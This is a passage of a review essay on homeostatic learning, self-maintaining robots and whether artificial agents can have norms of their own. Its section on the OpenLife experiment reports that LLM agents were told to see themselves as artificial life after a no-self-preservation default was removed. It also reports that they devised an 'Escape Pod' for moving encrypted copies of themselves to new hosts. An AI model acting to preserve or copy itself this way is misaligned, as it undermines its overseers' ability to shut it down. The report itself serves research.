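Candia-Rivera also differs from Man and Damasio on what counts as a body. He defines artificial interoception by a signal's role in the architecture rather than its physical source, so an estimate of the agent's own uncertainty can qualify alongside battery charge. A program with no hardware to protect could therefore count as interoceptive. He says explicitly that the framework doesn't imply subjective experience in artificial agents. The proposal has no experimental results so far, but he suggests testing it by comparing the full architecture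 with versions that have only one or two of its three modules. The full version should do better at tasks that require stability, adaptation and exploration together.

### Is the dependence only a line of code?

The agents in *Homeostatic Coupling* can't move when their energy is below −0.7 because a rule in the program stops them. If a programmer deletes the rule, a starving agent can walk to its food again. Such an agent may therefore seem no more vulnerable than a fictional character whose author has decided to make him ill.

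*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) gives the objection a philosophical basis by describing the work of Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, who argued in 1986 that computers are tools that express the intentions and commitments of their designers and users. On their view, a computation gets its meaning from its use, so a variable called "energy" would be energy only because researchers treat it that way. On the physical side, *Neural Computation Runs on Dissipative Structures Under Cyclic Calibration* (2026) points out that silicon and copper barely wear during computation and keep essentially the same properties after years of continuous use. A computer is therefore in the same condition whether it simulates a starving agent or a well-fed one.

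The dependence is a real causal process, no matter who wrote it. When the network in *Need is All You Need* classifies a digit, its learning rate changes, and this affects the numbers later stored in the computer's memory. But that doesn't make the change harmful, because a network with a learning rate of zero will last as long in memory as one that is learning well.

The physical robot allows a better reply. Its slowdown may also be a line of code, since many processors have a built-in rule that slows them when they get too hot. If an engineer deletes that rule, the processor runs at full speed for a while, then starts to make errors, and the heat may damage it permanently. Heat therefore makes the robot's controller depend on its body even without this safeguard, whereas the simulated controller depends on its body only through the line of code.

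The robot's overheating is real even though a designer chose to put the computer in the same casing as the motors, just as a bridge can collapse even though an engineer chose the steel. Whether this weakness also gives the robot norms of its own is a separate question.

This reply applies only to physical machines, so the research programme's simulations are models of vulnerability rather than examples of it, much as Di Paolo and Thompson said of simulated autonomy. It also covers only the hardware, because an engineer can still load a copy of the policy into a cooler machine.

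### Computations that die with their hardware

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022 that this separation between program and machine is optional. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) explains that ordinary software can move between computers because it is defined by an instruction set, a fixed specification of what each instruction does, which every chip of the right type implements. Hinton calls such a program immortal. A mortal computation has learned values that are useful only on one piece of hardware, so, in his words, "it dies with the hardware".

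A policy trained on one analog chip may not work when copied to another. Analog chips compute with continuous physical quantities, such as currents, instead of exact digits. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that manufacturing leaves small variations between these chips, and that a network which learns on a chip can compensate for that chip's variations. Suppose a connection needs a strength of 1, but its component passes on 10 per cent too much. Training settles on a setting of about 0.91. If the corresponding component on another chip passes on 10 per cent too little, the same setting gives a strength of only 0.82. A copied policy may have errors like this in thousands of connections.

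People usually want such hardware because it could save energy. Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, note that moving data between a processor and separate memory chips can take nearly 100 times as much power as doing arithmetic on the data. Hardware that computes inside its memory avoids much of that power use. They also claim that a system's intelligent behaviour is closely tied to its persisting in an environment that could destroy it, and they suggest that artificial general intelligence may require mortal computation. They connect this to enactivism and to the philosophical idea that death gives life some of its purpose.

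If the foraging robot had a mortal policy, an engineer could no longer load the old network into a new chassis after the lorry crushed the robot. At best, if records of the robot's behaviour survived, she could train a new chip to imitate it. This might recover most of the skill, but not the original settings.

Hardware of this kind doesn't fully support the broader claim, because a program can be impossible to copy and still not have to do anything to keep existing. If an engineer removes the analog chip from the robot and stores it in a drawer, the policy may survive for years without collecting any charge, as long as the chip holds its settings without power. Living neural tissue can't be stored like that. According to *Neural Computation Runs on Dissipative Structures*, it consumes its own structure as it computes, and an animal has to keep rebuilding it.

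## Robots and software agents that must pay for their own running

An animal has to find the food it needs for this rebuilding, and it usually has other things to do too. David McFarland, who studied animal behaviour, and Emmet Spier analysed the same difficulty for machines in 1997 as the two-resource problem. In the version that matters most to engineers, a robot has a job to do and a battery to refill, and it can't do both at once. It works, goes to find fuel, refuels and returns to work.

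### When to stop working

Suppose the litter is ten minutes' drive from the foraging robot's charging pad. Driving and collecting each use one percentage point of charge a minute, the pad restores two points a minute, and the robot always leaves the pad at 80 per cent. The only remaining choice is how low the charge should fall before the robot turns back.

| Charge when it turns back | Charge when it reaches the pad | Length of one cycle | Share of time spent collecting |
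| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 per cent | 50 per cent | 45 minutes | 22 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 20 per cent | 90 minutes | 44 per cent |
| 12 per cent | 2 per cent | 117 minutes | 50 per cent |

A robot that turns back at 60 per cent battery spends most of its time charging or travelling to and from the charger. Waiting until 30 per cent doubles the share of time it works. Waiting until 12 per cent adds only a little more and leaves two minutes of driving in reserve, so a parked car blocking its path would strand it. The best turning point depends on how often the path is blocked, which the robot could learn from experience but no drive function contains.

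The robot could also fail by switching too often. If it always served the larger need, it would leave the pad after a few minutes, once the litter backlog exceeded its charge deficit, and waste its charge travelling. Spier and McFarland examined a simple rule that avoids much of this. The robot multiplies each deficit by the strength of the cue that the resource is nearby, then serves the need with the larger product. Suppose the charge deficit is 4 and the backlog of work is 5. At the pad, the cue for charge might be 0.9 and the cue for litter 0.4, so charging scores 3.6 and working scores 2. The robot keeps charging even though the backlog is larger. It will also top up when it happens to pass a pad. The rule did well in their simulations, and it involves no learning.

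The work a robot does need not be one of its bodily needs. A robot that only kept its battery full would regulate its charge perfectly, but its owner would get rid of it because it did no work. McFarland compared a robot's success with its customers to an animal's reproductive success. In the 1990s he and the computer scientist Luc Steels linked work to fuel in an arena in Brussels. Lamps in boxes drew on the same electricity supply as the charging station. When a robot pushed against a box, the lamp inside dimmed for a while, which left more power for charging. The robots therefore had to work for their fuel, although the experimenters had designed the whole arrangement.

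### Robots that digest their food

Ioannis Ieropoulos, Chris Melhuish, John Greenman and their colleagues in Bristol built the EcoBots, robots that ran on microbial fuel cells instead of ordinary rechargeable batteries. In these cells, bacteria break down food and pass electrons to an electrode. The current was tiny, so the robot stored the charge in capacitors. When the voltage reached an upper threshold, a circuit connected the motor, and the robot moved until the voltage fell to a lower threshold. It then waited for the bacteria to recharge the capacitors.

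EcoBot-II, from the mid-2000s, ran for twelve days on eight dead flies, one in each fuel cell. It moved towards a light a few centimetres at a time, with long pauses, and sent temperature readings by radio. The researchers had loaded the flies by hand. EcoBot-III, from 2010, could take in food and water within its enclosure and expel its waste, and it ran for about a week.

In these robots the link between energy and behaviour is physical. A poorly fed EcoBot moves less often because its capacitors take longer to fill, without any programmed rule to slow it down. If it also has to travel to its food, it is vulnerable, because a shortage makes the next meal harder to reach. But it has no reward function, and its policy, if it can be said to have one, is a fixed circuit that does not learn from shortages.

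The bacteria in an EcoBot's fuel cells are precarious, since they maintain their own metabolism and die if they go without food for long enough. The robot's circuit and wheels would remain intact if the bacteria died, and an engineer could replace the dead culture and switch the same robot on again. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute the bacteria's needs to the robot.

### Bodies that heal or grow

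Man and Damasio wanted soft materials mainly because they can register damage. Engineers have also made soft materials that repair it. In 2017, Seppe Terryn, Bram Vanderborght and colleagues in Brussels reported a soft gripper, a soft hand and artificial muscles that could recover from cuts. They used a polymer whose chemical bonds break when it is heated and re-form as it cools. Somebody has to supply the heat, so the robot doesn't heal while it is working.

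In 2022, Robert Shepherd's laboratory at Cornell reported a soft, four-legged robot that detects cuts with light-carrying fibres inside it. When the researchers punctured a leg, the material closed each hole in about a minute at room temperature, and the robot could change its gait in response to the damage it sensed.

Neither group trained its robots on homeostatic reward. Their work therefore shows that soft bodies can sense damage and recover from it, but doesn't test Man and Damasio's proposal that such a body could also give a learning system its goals. Self-healing might even work against that aim. If a skin closes its own holes whatever the controller does, a bad decision does the robot less harm, and the policy has less influence on whether the body lasts. The policy would have more influence if healing used up stored charge or worked only when the robot kept still.

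In 2025, Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Columbia described what they call robot metabolism. Their rule was that a robot may receive energy and parts from outside but no physical help with its assembly. They built their robots from Truss Links, bars that can lengthen and shorten and have magnetic connectors at their ends. Separate links crawled together and joined into flat shapes, which then folded into three-dimensional ones. A tetrahedron picked up one more link and used it like a walking stick, which made it more than 66 per cent faster downhill.

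A robot built from Truss Links is closer to a self-maintaining body than anything in the simulations, because a robot that can take in a working link can in principle replace a broken one. The resemblance to metabolism is limited, however, because the robot cannot make its own parts as a bacterium does. New links, each with its own motor, electronics and battery, are made only in a workshop. The study was also about how robots build their bodies, and none of the growth came from a policy trained to keep an internal variable near a setpoint.

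### Homeostatic learning on physical robots

AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI*, which describes a proposal by Sungwoo Lee and colleagues, lists battery level, motor temperature, mechanical wear and damage among the things that robots already measure about themselves. These readings now mostly trigger fixed responses, such as an order to dock at 15 per cent charge. Lee and colleagues would let the readings influence what the robot learns and decides. They also plan to study how bodily damage changes an agent's attention and planning.

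A robot can learn to recharge without a reward that depends on its battery level. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to steer a humanoid robot to a charging station, and a reward for arriving is enough for that purpose.

Among physical robots, social robots have used homeostatic reward the most. The review *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* describes a group of studies in which the robot's goal was to maximize its "well-being". Each drive has an activation level, and a drive below that level has no effect on behaviour. Above it, the motivation is the drive plus a term for outside circumstances. With an activation level of 2, the foraging robot would ignore a charging pad while its charge deficit was 1, however close the pad was. At a deficit of 4 it would respond, and more strongly with a pad in view. Spier and McFarland's rule has no cut-off because it multiplies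 the need by the cue, so a small need combined with a strong cue can still determine what the robot does.

*A Bio-Inspired Dopamine Model for Robots with Autonomous Decision-Making* describes a small social robot called Mini. Its designers trained the decision-making model in simulation, then ran it on the real robot for 300 time steps. All of Mini's deficits started at 50, which made its well-being 50 out of 100. The robot raised its well-being to about 90 and kept it near there. It could never reach 100, because it could correct only one deficit at a time while the others grew. Mini thus faces something like McFarland and Spier's two-resource problem, but with more resources.

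But the deficits include hunger and thirst, and a robot has no use for food or water. Reachy, the robot in *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training* (2024), also has hunger and thirst, along with a third need, curiosity. The need furthest from its setpoint determines Reachy's motivation, which the robot expresses with a two-syllable babble, chosen at first by trial and error. This is a sensible way to study how a person and a robot come to understand each other, but the hunger and thirst belong to a simulated body, and Reachy's motors would run as well as before if its "hunger" rose to its maximum.

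Motor temperature is a real internal variable, and a walking robot can fail if its controller ignores it. Under heavy loads, heat builds up until a protection system may stop the robot mid-task. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave a walking policy its motors' temperatures as inputs and added rewards that discourage overheating. In tests with heat-limiting control, a real quadruped carrying 3 kilograms walked over several kinds of terrain for more than 13 minutes, while its ordinary policy alone overheated the motors in about 5.

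This is close to half of what the foraging robot does. The reward depends on a real bodily quantity, and the policy's mistakes have physical consequences. It is only partly homeostatic, because the temperature constraint sets a ceiling instead of a setpoint, and the robot's purpose is still to walk where its operator sends it. In that second respect it resembles Candia-Rivera's formula, which subtracts a bodily penalty from a task reward.

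Yoshida and colleagues make the most direct claim about homeostatic reinforcement learning on real machines. Their overview calls it a robust framework "capable of operating in real-world systems" and cites *Synthesising integrated robot behaviour through reinforcement learning for homeostasis*, a 2024 preprint by Yoshida, Hoshinori Kanazawa and Yasuo Kuniyoshi. The phrase suggests physical hardware, but the overview doesn't describe the robot or say what it regulated or how well it performed, and Yoshida is an author of both works. The citation is therefore some evidence that the method has run outside simulation, but the regulated variable could have been a real battery charge or, as in Mini, a number that stood for a need.

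| System | What it regulates | Policy learned from homeostatic reward? | Who does the repairs | What is lost on failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EcoBot-II and EcoBot-III | Stored electricity, through a circuit with two thresholds | No | People | Movement, and in a long famine the bacteria |
| Brussels soft gripper and hand | No variable with a setpoint | No | The material, once someone heats it | The use of the part until it heals |
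| Cornell four-legged soft robot | No variable with a setpoint, though it senses damage | No | The material, at room temperature | Some mobility until the hole closes |
| Truss Links | No variable with a setpoint | No | The robot can add links that people have made | The assembled shape; working links can be reused |
| Mini | A well-being score that includes hunger and thirst | Yes, in simulation | People | Points on the score |
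| Heat-aware quadruped | Motor temperature, kept below a limit | In part, alongside reward for walking | People | The rest of the job, and possibly a motor |

The pattern in the table probably arises because policies learn by failing, and failures are harmless in a simulator but not on hardware. If the real foraging robot drained its battery a thousand times, somebody would have to carry it to a charging pad each time, and overheating it that often would ruin the motors. Designers therefore have good reason to train a policy on simulated shortages first, as Mini's designers did.

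### Six language models on an allowance

Every call to a large language model, a neural network trained to produce text, uses computing time that somebody pays for. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) turned this cost into a kind of metabolism. Each call reduces an agent's budget, and an agent whose budget runs out counts as dead. They gave six agents memory, internet access and ways to take payments, but no assigned task, and reported on about twelve weeks of the experiment, up to mid-June 2026. Two agents used a Claude model, two used Gemini, one used GPT and one used a local model.

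At first, a timer woke each agent every five minutes, and each overnight waking cost a few cents. Most of the daily budget went on waking agents that did nothing and went back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves.

The agents first tried to earn money by mass posting, but this drew little response, and someone dismissed it as "slop". Payment services rejected them, and many websites required a phone number or a test to show that the visitor was human. The agents then tried writing things that only they could write, and building relationships instead of broadcasting. None of them earned enough to keep running before its starting balance of 600 dollars ran out. From 9 May the researchers paid a basic income of 15 dollars a day.

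Around the 79th day, an agent called sami collected its essays into a short book and put it on sale. Six days later a stranger bought a copy for 5 dollars, the first money any of the agents had earned on its own. The sale would cover eight hours of the basic income, which came to roughly 550 dollars between 9 May and mid-June at the daily rate.

Masumori and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to an internet designed for people and partly to the agents. The language models were much better at solving problems they were given than at finding problems whose solutions would have kept them running. In terms of the two-resource problem, the agents could do work but hadn't found any that paid for fuel.

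Besides giving money, people created accounts, repaired failures, and added sensors and tools while the experiment ran, often at an agent's request. A seventh agent, which didn't have to pay for its own running, applied changes to the code under human supervision. The researchers didn't direct the agents' daily activities. They disclose the help people gave and regard it as a substitute for an environment that doesn't yet exist for such agents.

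The researchers also changed the agents' instructions. The platform's defaults described a personal assistant with no independent goals and told it not to pursue self-preservation. In late April the researchers replaced this with a description of the agents as "artificial life, living in the real world". Spontaneous activity, defined as messages sent when nobody had written in the previous fifteen minutes, then rose steeply. The researchers made other changes during the run and can't separate their effects, but they think this one plausibly drove much of the increase. The agents could also find out online that they were in an artificial-life experiment. For both reasons, their talk of survival is weak evidence that the budget had made them care about surviving.

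### A budget without a reward

Like homeostatic reinforcement learning, OpenLife has an internal quantity that runs down and a boundary at which activity ends. But it has no setpoint or drive function, and it computes no reward from the balance. A homeostatic agent with a squared drive, a setpoint of 300 dollars and units of 10 dollars would have a deficit of 5 units at a balance of 250 dollars. A 5-dollar sale would reduce the deficit to 4.5 and the drive from 25 to 20.25, for a reward of 4.75. A learning algorithm would then adjust the network's weights, the numbers set by training, to make whatever led to the sale more likely.

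In OpenLife, a language model evaluates the agent's recent actions and their outcomes in words. Another process then revises a text file of advice, keeping only changes that recur across episodes. The agent reads the file the next time it wakes and may follow or ignore the advice. Masumori and colleagues chose words over a single numerical score because they think a score would bring back the fixed objective they wanted to avoid. They have not yet measured how well this form of learning works.

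The underlying model doesn't change. If sami learns to distrust unsolicited emails, the lesson goes into sami's files, and the other agent that uses the same Claude model doesn't learn it unless sami passes it on. The policy of such an agent therefore consists of files that change with the agent's experience and weights that a company trained for other purposes and keeps whether or not sami can pay.

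Money is a real resource here in the sense that a company can stop answering calls when nobody pays. The local model is a less clear case, since no outside company bills for each call and the researchers presumably set the price. Masumori and colleagues don't claim to have created artificial life or an operationally closed system, and they say that the agents don't sustain themselves.

Exhausting the budget also destroys very little. After about ten weeks, the main part of sami's memory held 2,690 linked items, which can stay on disk without any calls to the model. When the starting balances ran out, a new allowance kept the agents going. The agents devised an "Escape Pod" procedure for losing a host computer. Once the other agents agree that the host is dead, an encrypted copy of the agent may move elsewhere.

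## Whose norms the agent follows

The researchers who ran OpenLife set the size of each allowance and decided that an agent with no money left counted as dead. Designers make similar decisions for a homeostatic agent, so critics conclude that a robot that looks after its battery is still only doing what its designer wants.

### The imposed-norm argument

The critics' reasoning has four steps:

1. A norm is an agent's own only if it arises from the organisation whose persistence depends on meeting it.
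2. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, a designer writes the regulated variables, the setpoints, the drive function and (in a simulation) the viability boundary.
3. The designer could replace all of these and leave the learning algorithm unchanged.
4. The norms that the agent learns to follow are therefore the designer's.

The argument grew out of enactive cognitive science. In a 2003 paper on robots modelled on organisms, Di Paolo granted that robots with bodies improved on earlier artificial intelligence, but wrote that "something fundamental is still missing" (quoted in Froese and Ziemke, 2009, *Enactive artificial intelligence*). In 2005 he traced norms to self-production, arguing that a cell that keeps rebuilding itself thereby has a standard to meet, which is to continue as a distinct unit. He returned to organism-like robots in a 2010 paper.

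Froese and Ziemke ask how to build a system for which features of the world matter from its own perspective, not only its designer's. Giving the system a body may not be enough. In John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980, a man follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters without understanding any of them. Searle argued that the man would understand no more if some of the characters came from a robot's camera and others moved its arms. A battery gauge is one more input, so on Searle's reasoning interoception wouldn't help either.

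Froese and Ziemke require an artificial agent to generate its own identity as a system and to regulate its interactions with the environment so that it stays viable. Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, point out that someone outside the system could define what counts as viable, but that this would conflict with the first requirement. The simulated quadruped that balances two nutrients has this problem, because its viability limit is a number in a program and it does nothing to produce itself.

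Enactive writers care about who owns a norm partly because they think an agent's needs explain how it picks out what is relevant. Rafiee and Sutton argue that any two things are similar in countless ways, and that an agent's goals and needs determine which similarities matter. To an overheating robot, for example, the shadows of a tree and a van are alike. But a robot trained on its designer's setpoints would also learn to treat them alike, so this behavior isn't evidence that the need belongs to the robot.

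### Who evaluates, and by what standard

Rafiee and Sutton ask whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour and where its criteria come from. These two questions help show where the disagreement lies. The table gives their answers for several kinds of system and adds homeostatic reinforcement learning, which isn't among their examples.

| Kind of system | How it evaluates its behaviour | Where the criteria come from |
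| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised learning | It doesn't; an outside signal marks each output right or wrong | Labels that people supplied |
| Symbolic planning | It checks whether stated conditions hold, usually with a yes or no | Goals that someone fixed in advance |
| Setpoint control | It tracks its distance from a target at each moment | A target from outside |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | It assesses whole courses of action, including delayed effects | A reward function from outside |
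| Curiosity and similar motives | It rewards itself for getting better at predicting or controlling things | A general rule, applied to the agent's own progress |
| Homeostatic reinforcement learning | It assesses whole courses of action by their effects on its internal state | A designer's drive function, applied to the agent's own state |

Rafiee and Sutton count curiosity as a step towards agent-centred evaluation, because its standards are less rigidly fixed in advance. Two robots with the same curiosity rule may value different things if one has explored only gravel and the other only grass. Homeostatic reward has some of the same flexibility, since two robots with the same drive function will value a charging pad differently if only one has a full battery. In both cases, a designer wrote the rule that turns the robot's circumstances into reward.

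A robot with a frozen policy doesn't evaluate, because all the evaluating happened during training. If a norm must guide behaviour in the present, and not just explain how the behaviour came about, then there is less normativity in this robot than in one that is still learning.

### Can a bacterium make a mistake?

Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo, in *The only wrong cell is the dead one*, deny that a lone organism follows any norms. If they are right, the contrast between the bacterium and the robot is doubtful because it assumes that the bacterium follows norms.

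On one view, a single cell has only dispositions, as sugar is disposed to dissolve in water. A norm differs from a disposition in that it can restrain one. An example is Manolo, a heavy smoker who lights a cigarette whenever he sees one. His doctor warns him about lung disease and he stops, although he still has the urge to smoke. Nobody can correct a bacterium in this way.

Heras-Escribano and colleagues take their main argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to add 2 and gets every sum below 1,000 right. When the teacher asks for 1,000 + 2, he answers 1,004 and insists that he is doing the same as before, because he took the rule to be "add 2 up to 1,000, then 4 up to 2,000". Any answer he gives will fit some rule. If he alone decides which rule he is following, he can never be wrong, so calling him right means nothing. Heras-Escribano and colleagues conclude that norms require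 a community whose members can correct one another.

Reinforcement learning has a version of the same difficulty. Every policy is optimal for some reward function, even if only one that gives the same reward whatever the agent does. A robot that stops charging at 90 per cent may be overshooting a setpoint of 80 or meeting a setpoint of 90, and an engineer has to look up the setpoint in the file to find out which.

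On the community view, all norms depend on other people, so it is no objection that somebody else set the robot's. The robot and the bacterium still fall short, because neither is aware that it could be wrong.

Julius Adler reported in 1969 that bacteria are attracted to some substances that they hardly metabolise. An enactivist can call it a mistake when a bacterium swims towards a chemical it can't use, because the bacterium gains nothing by it. Heras-Escribano and colleagues would say that the chemical triggered a disposition. They accept that a cell's behaviour may fail to keep it alive, but not that this makes the behaviour incorrect.

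They also accuse enactivists of arguing in a circle. In the account they criticise, an agent is an individual because of its actions, its movements count as actions because they follow norms, and those norms require the individual to keep itself going. Enactivists can avoid this circle by starting with Di Paolo and Thompson's procedure for finding an operationally closed system, which identifies the individual without referring to actions or norms.

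I think a good part of what remains is a dispute about the word "norm".

Heras-Escribano and colleagues accept that a cell's behaviour is goal-directed and can succeed or fail. That is nearly all the imposed-norm argument needs, because its requirement can be stated without the word "norm". Whatever pursues the goal must depend on reaching it for its own existence. A bacterium that pursues sugar meets this requirement, but a robot that pursues litter doesn't.

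Animals that die for others are harder to explain if an agent's norms come only from its own persistence. A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, so every such sting would be a failure. *The Problem of Meaning* mentions that an insect colony can count as an autonomous system. An enactivist could therefore say that the sting succeeds by the colony's standard, but then the bee would be following a norm that isn't strictly its own.

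Accounts based on evolutionary function explain the bee's sting more easily. According to philosophers such as Ruth Millikan, the function of a sting is whatever earlier stings did that explains why bees still have stings. So a sting that drives off a bear has performed its function even if the bee dies.

On this type of account, the foraging robot's policy may have functions too. Training kept the changes that got the robot to a pad in time, so a policy that steers past the pad would be malfunctioning. But a tin opener also has a function, and nothing is at stake for it. Even if a history of selection sets a standard for something, it doesn't follow that the thing gains anything by meeting it.

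### Setpoints that evolution wrote

Mammals keep their blood near 37 °C because they inherited that target through evolution, not because they chose it. If a norm is imposed whenever something other than the agent set it, then animals' norms are imposed too.

In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated a world with plants to eat and predators to avoid. Each agent inherited two neural networks. One scored the agent's current situation and stayed fixed for life. The other chose actions and learned from a reward that was positive when the score rose and negative when it fell. This is close to homeostatic reward, except that the scoring evolved instead of being written by a programmer. Agents whose scoring led them to eat well left more descendants than agents whose scoring led them to starve. Populations that combined evolution with learning tended to last longer than populations with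 only one of the two.

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto asked in 2009 where rewards come from, and extended the work with Jonathan Sorg in 2010. They trained agents on many candidate reward functions and kept the functions whose agents scored best on a separate measure of fitness. In one experiment, food and water were in different corners of a small grid, and an agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Fitness depended only on how long the agent spent not hungry, but the best reward functions penalised thirst as well as hunger, because this helped agents with limited time learn to drink first. Evolution could have given animals a dislike of thirst in much the same way, because it improved their fitness.

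A roboticist could use such a search to set the foraging robot's preferred charge and temperature, by keeping the values with which robots last longest. The values would then depend on what the robot's body can withstand rather than on the designer's guess, but the designer would still have chosen survival time as the criterion. Nobody has to make that choice in nature, where lineages that fail to reproduce disappear. Ackley and Littman's world had no explicit measure of fitness either, although they decided how much energy a plant contained.

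Enactivists reply, with good reason, that the origin of a norm and its role in the agent's present organisation are different questions. Evolution explains how a mammal came to maintain a body temperature of 37 °C. That temperature matters to the mammal now because the enzymes and membranes it is made of work badly far from 37 °C. A mammal that came into existence by chance this morning would need to stay warm just as much.

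But if origins don't matter, as the rejoinder holds, then the critics can't base their argument on a designer having written the setpoints. In 2010 Craig Venter's team chemically synthesized a bacterial genome, mostly copied from a natural one, and put it into a cell, which then grew and divided. The resulting bacteria need nutrients like any others, and they would still need them if the team had designed every gene from scratch.

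In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) distinguishes organisms from algorithms partly by where their goals come from. He writes that an organism's primary goal is to stay alive and "nobody told it to do so", whereas an algorithm's goals always come ultimately from a human being. But origin alone doesn't distinguish the two, because people made the synthetic bacterium for their own purposes and it still has to keep itself alive.

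### Moving the setpoint

The remaining claim is that someone could replace the norms while the learner stayed the same. One way to test this claim is to move a setpoint to a value that ruins the body and see what, if anything, opposes the change.

In the nutrition study, the quadruped's setpoint for each nutrient is 0, and it dies if a nutrient level goes above 1. If a programmer moved the setpoint to 1.5, the agent would get a reward for each ball it ate until the program ended the episode. If the programmer also raised the limit from 1 to 3, the agent could live at 1.5 with the same legs and sensors, so nothing about the simulated body made 0 a better level than 1.5.

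A vulnerable simulated agent can follow fewer setpoints. The agents in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* can't move when their energy is below −0.7. If the setpoint were −0.8, an agent without a partner could reach it but not hold it, because it could no longer fetch food. Its energy would keep falling, and the episode would end 200 steps later. The agent might therefore learn to keep its energy just above −0.7. Its body imposes this limit only through a rule that the programmer can delete.

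Suppose somebody changes the foraging robot's temperature setpoint from 40 °C to 200 °C, which is hotter than ordinary motor insulation can stand. If the robot trains in a simulator that doesn't model burnt insulation, it will learn to climb slopes in full sun and avoid shade, and it will learn this as readily as it learned to keep cool. When the engineer loads the policy onto the real robot, the motors burn out.

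The designer chose the target temperature of 40 °C but did not choose the fact that 200 °C would ruin the robot. A doctor who tells a patient to lower his blood pressure also imposes a standard, though it can still be what the patient needs. However, a car has limits like the robot's too. Its engine seizes without oil whatever the owner prefers, and people say the car needs oil, but few think that anything matters to the car.

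Animals' bodies, too, often fail to reject a harmful setpoint. Rats with damage to one part of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, overeat until they are obese and then keep their weight near the new level. Breeders have selected meat chickens for such strong appetites that farmers have to ration the breeding birds, which would otherwise overeat and become unhealthy. An animal can learn to pursue a harmful target about as well as a healthy one.

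The claim about replacement is therefore true of the robot, but it is also partly true of animals, so it doesn't distinguish the two. They differ in what the resulting damage destroys. A mammal whose brain defended a body temperature of 45 °C would soon die, along with the neurons that set the target and those that learned to pursue it. When the robot's motors burn out, the target of 200 and the policy that pursued it are still in the file.

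| System | What opposes a ruinous setpoint | What failure destroys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain simulated agent | A limit in the program, which a programmer can move | The episode |
| Vulnerable simulated agent | The same limit and a rule that links energy to movement, both of which a programmer can change | The episode |
| Physical robot | The materials of its body | The motors, but not the setpoint or the policy |
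| Animal | The materials of its body | The animal, including the tissue that held the setpoint and did the learning |

A narrower version of the argument passes the test. Under this version, regardless of who wrote the setpoint, a standard is the agent's own only if following a bad one would eventually destroy whatever holds the standard and acts on it. The foraging robot does not meet this condition, though a physical robot comes closer than either simulated agent.

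### Norms without setpoints

Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem by looking for a goal that contains no setpoint for a designer to choose. Guckelsberger and Salge propose empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can affect what it will sense later. In symbols,

E = max I(A; S′)

A is the agent's action and S′ is its next sensor reading. I is the mutual information between them, the number of bits the action reveals about the reading. The maximum is over all the probabilities the agent could assign to its actions. If each action fully determines the next reading, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can produce.

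Suppose the foraging robot has eight commands. In the open, each takes it to a different spot, so its empowerment is 3 bits. If it is wedged in a corner and six of the commands don't move it, there are three possible outcomes and its empowerment is about 1.6 bits. With a flat battery, all eight commands have the same result, so its empowerment is zero.

Guckelsberger and Salge treat zero empowerment as the viability boundary, because an agent that can't affect anything it senses can't recover without help. They think this is better than tracking an energy level, because a switched-off robot may have a full battery but has zero empowerment. They also note that keeping empowerment above zero preserves the agent's ability to keep it above zero. They compare this to how an organism maintains its own organisation, and claim that it amounts to closure.

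Empowerment can signal danger without a drive function. An agent crossing a narrow bridge in a high wind might have a body that can only be intact or destroyed. Its empowerment is still lower near the edge than in the middle, because a gust there is more likely to leave it unable to act, so the designer doesn't have to write a penalty for being near the edge. In an earlier simulation by Guckelsberger and Daniel Polani, agents that maximised empowerment sustained themselves even when energy was scarce.

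Over a single step, the robot has 3 bits of empowerment whether its battery is at 80 per cent or 5 per cent. The two charge levels give different values only if the calculation covers a period long enough for the emptier battery to run out. So a designer still chooses the period, along with the sensors and the available actions.

The designer also chooses whether the agent maximises or minimises empowerment. If the same program minimised it, the robot would seek out corners and flat batteries. Reversing the sign is another form of the setpoint test, and empowerment does no better on it than homeostatic reward. Guckelsberger and Salge concede that maximising empowerment doesn't make an agent's existence precarious. They argue that it would express genuine concern in an agent whose existence was already precarious. But then the precariousness makes the concern genuine, and a well-chosen drive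 function might do the same for that agent.

*The Problem of Meaning* makes a similar suggestion based on Friston's free-energy theory, that minimising expected free energy could be an intrinsic norm for an artificial agent. Free energy is a quantity that an agent can calculate and that is never lower than its surprise, a measure of how improbable its state is. Expected free energy is the free energy the agent predicts for a planned sequence of actions. It is lower for plans that lead to sensations the agent prefers or reduce the agent's uncertainty about its surroundings.

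The restriction to planned actions matters because minimising free energy is too common to be a norm by itself. On one description, even two pendulums that swing into step on a shared beam minimise free energy. But they can't choose between courses of action, as an agent that minimises expected free energy can. The paper's main example is a simulated bacterium by Alexander Tschantz and colleagues. It runs forward when it predicts that running will take it towards food, and tumbles to a new direction when it predicts that tumbling will give it more information.

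A programmer gave this bacterium its preference for food. If the programmer had made it prefer the toxic direction, it would swim that way by the same rule, and nothing in the simulation would be harmed unless the programmer had also written a rule about poison. Minimising expected free energy determines how an agent pursues its preferences, but it doesn't supply them. *The Problem of Meaning* also notes that most models of this kind avoid the problem of relevance by specifying in advance which plans the agent can consider.

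The paper acknowledges Di Paolo and Thompson's point that a model of autonomy may not itself be autonomous. It also discusses an objection by Froese, one of its own authors, and Shigeru Taguchi. Froese and Taguchi argue that in a fully deterministic simulation, the program's dynamics already fix what the agent does, so meaning can't make a difference. They want some indeterminacy in how the agent engages with its environment. It's hard to see how that would help here, because adding random numbers to the simulated bacterium would make its behaviour less predictable without making its preferences any more its own.

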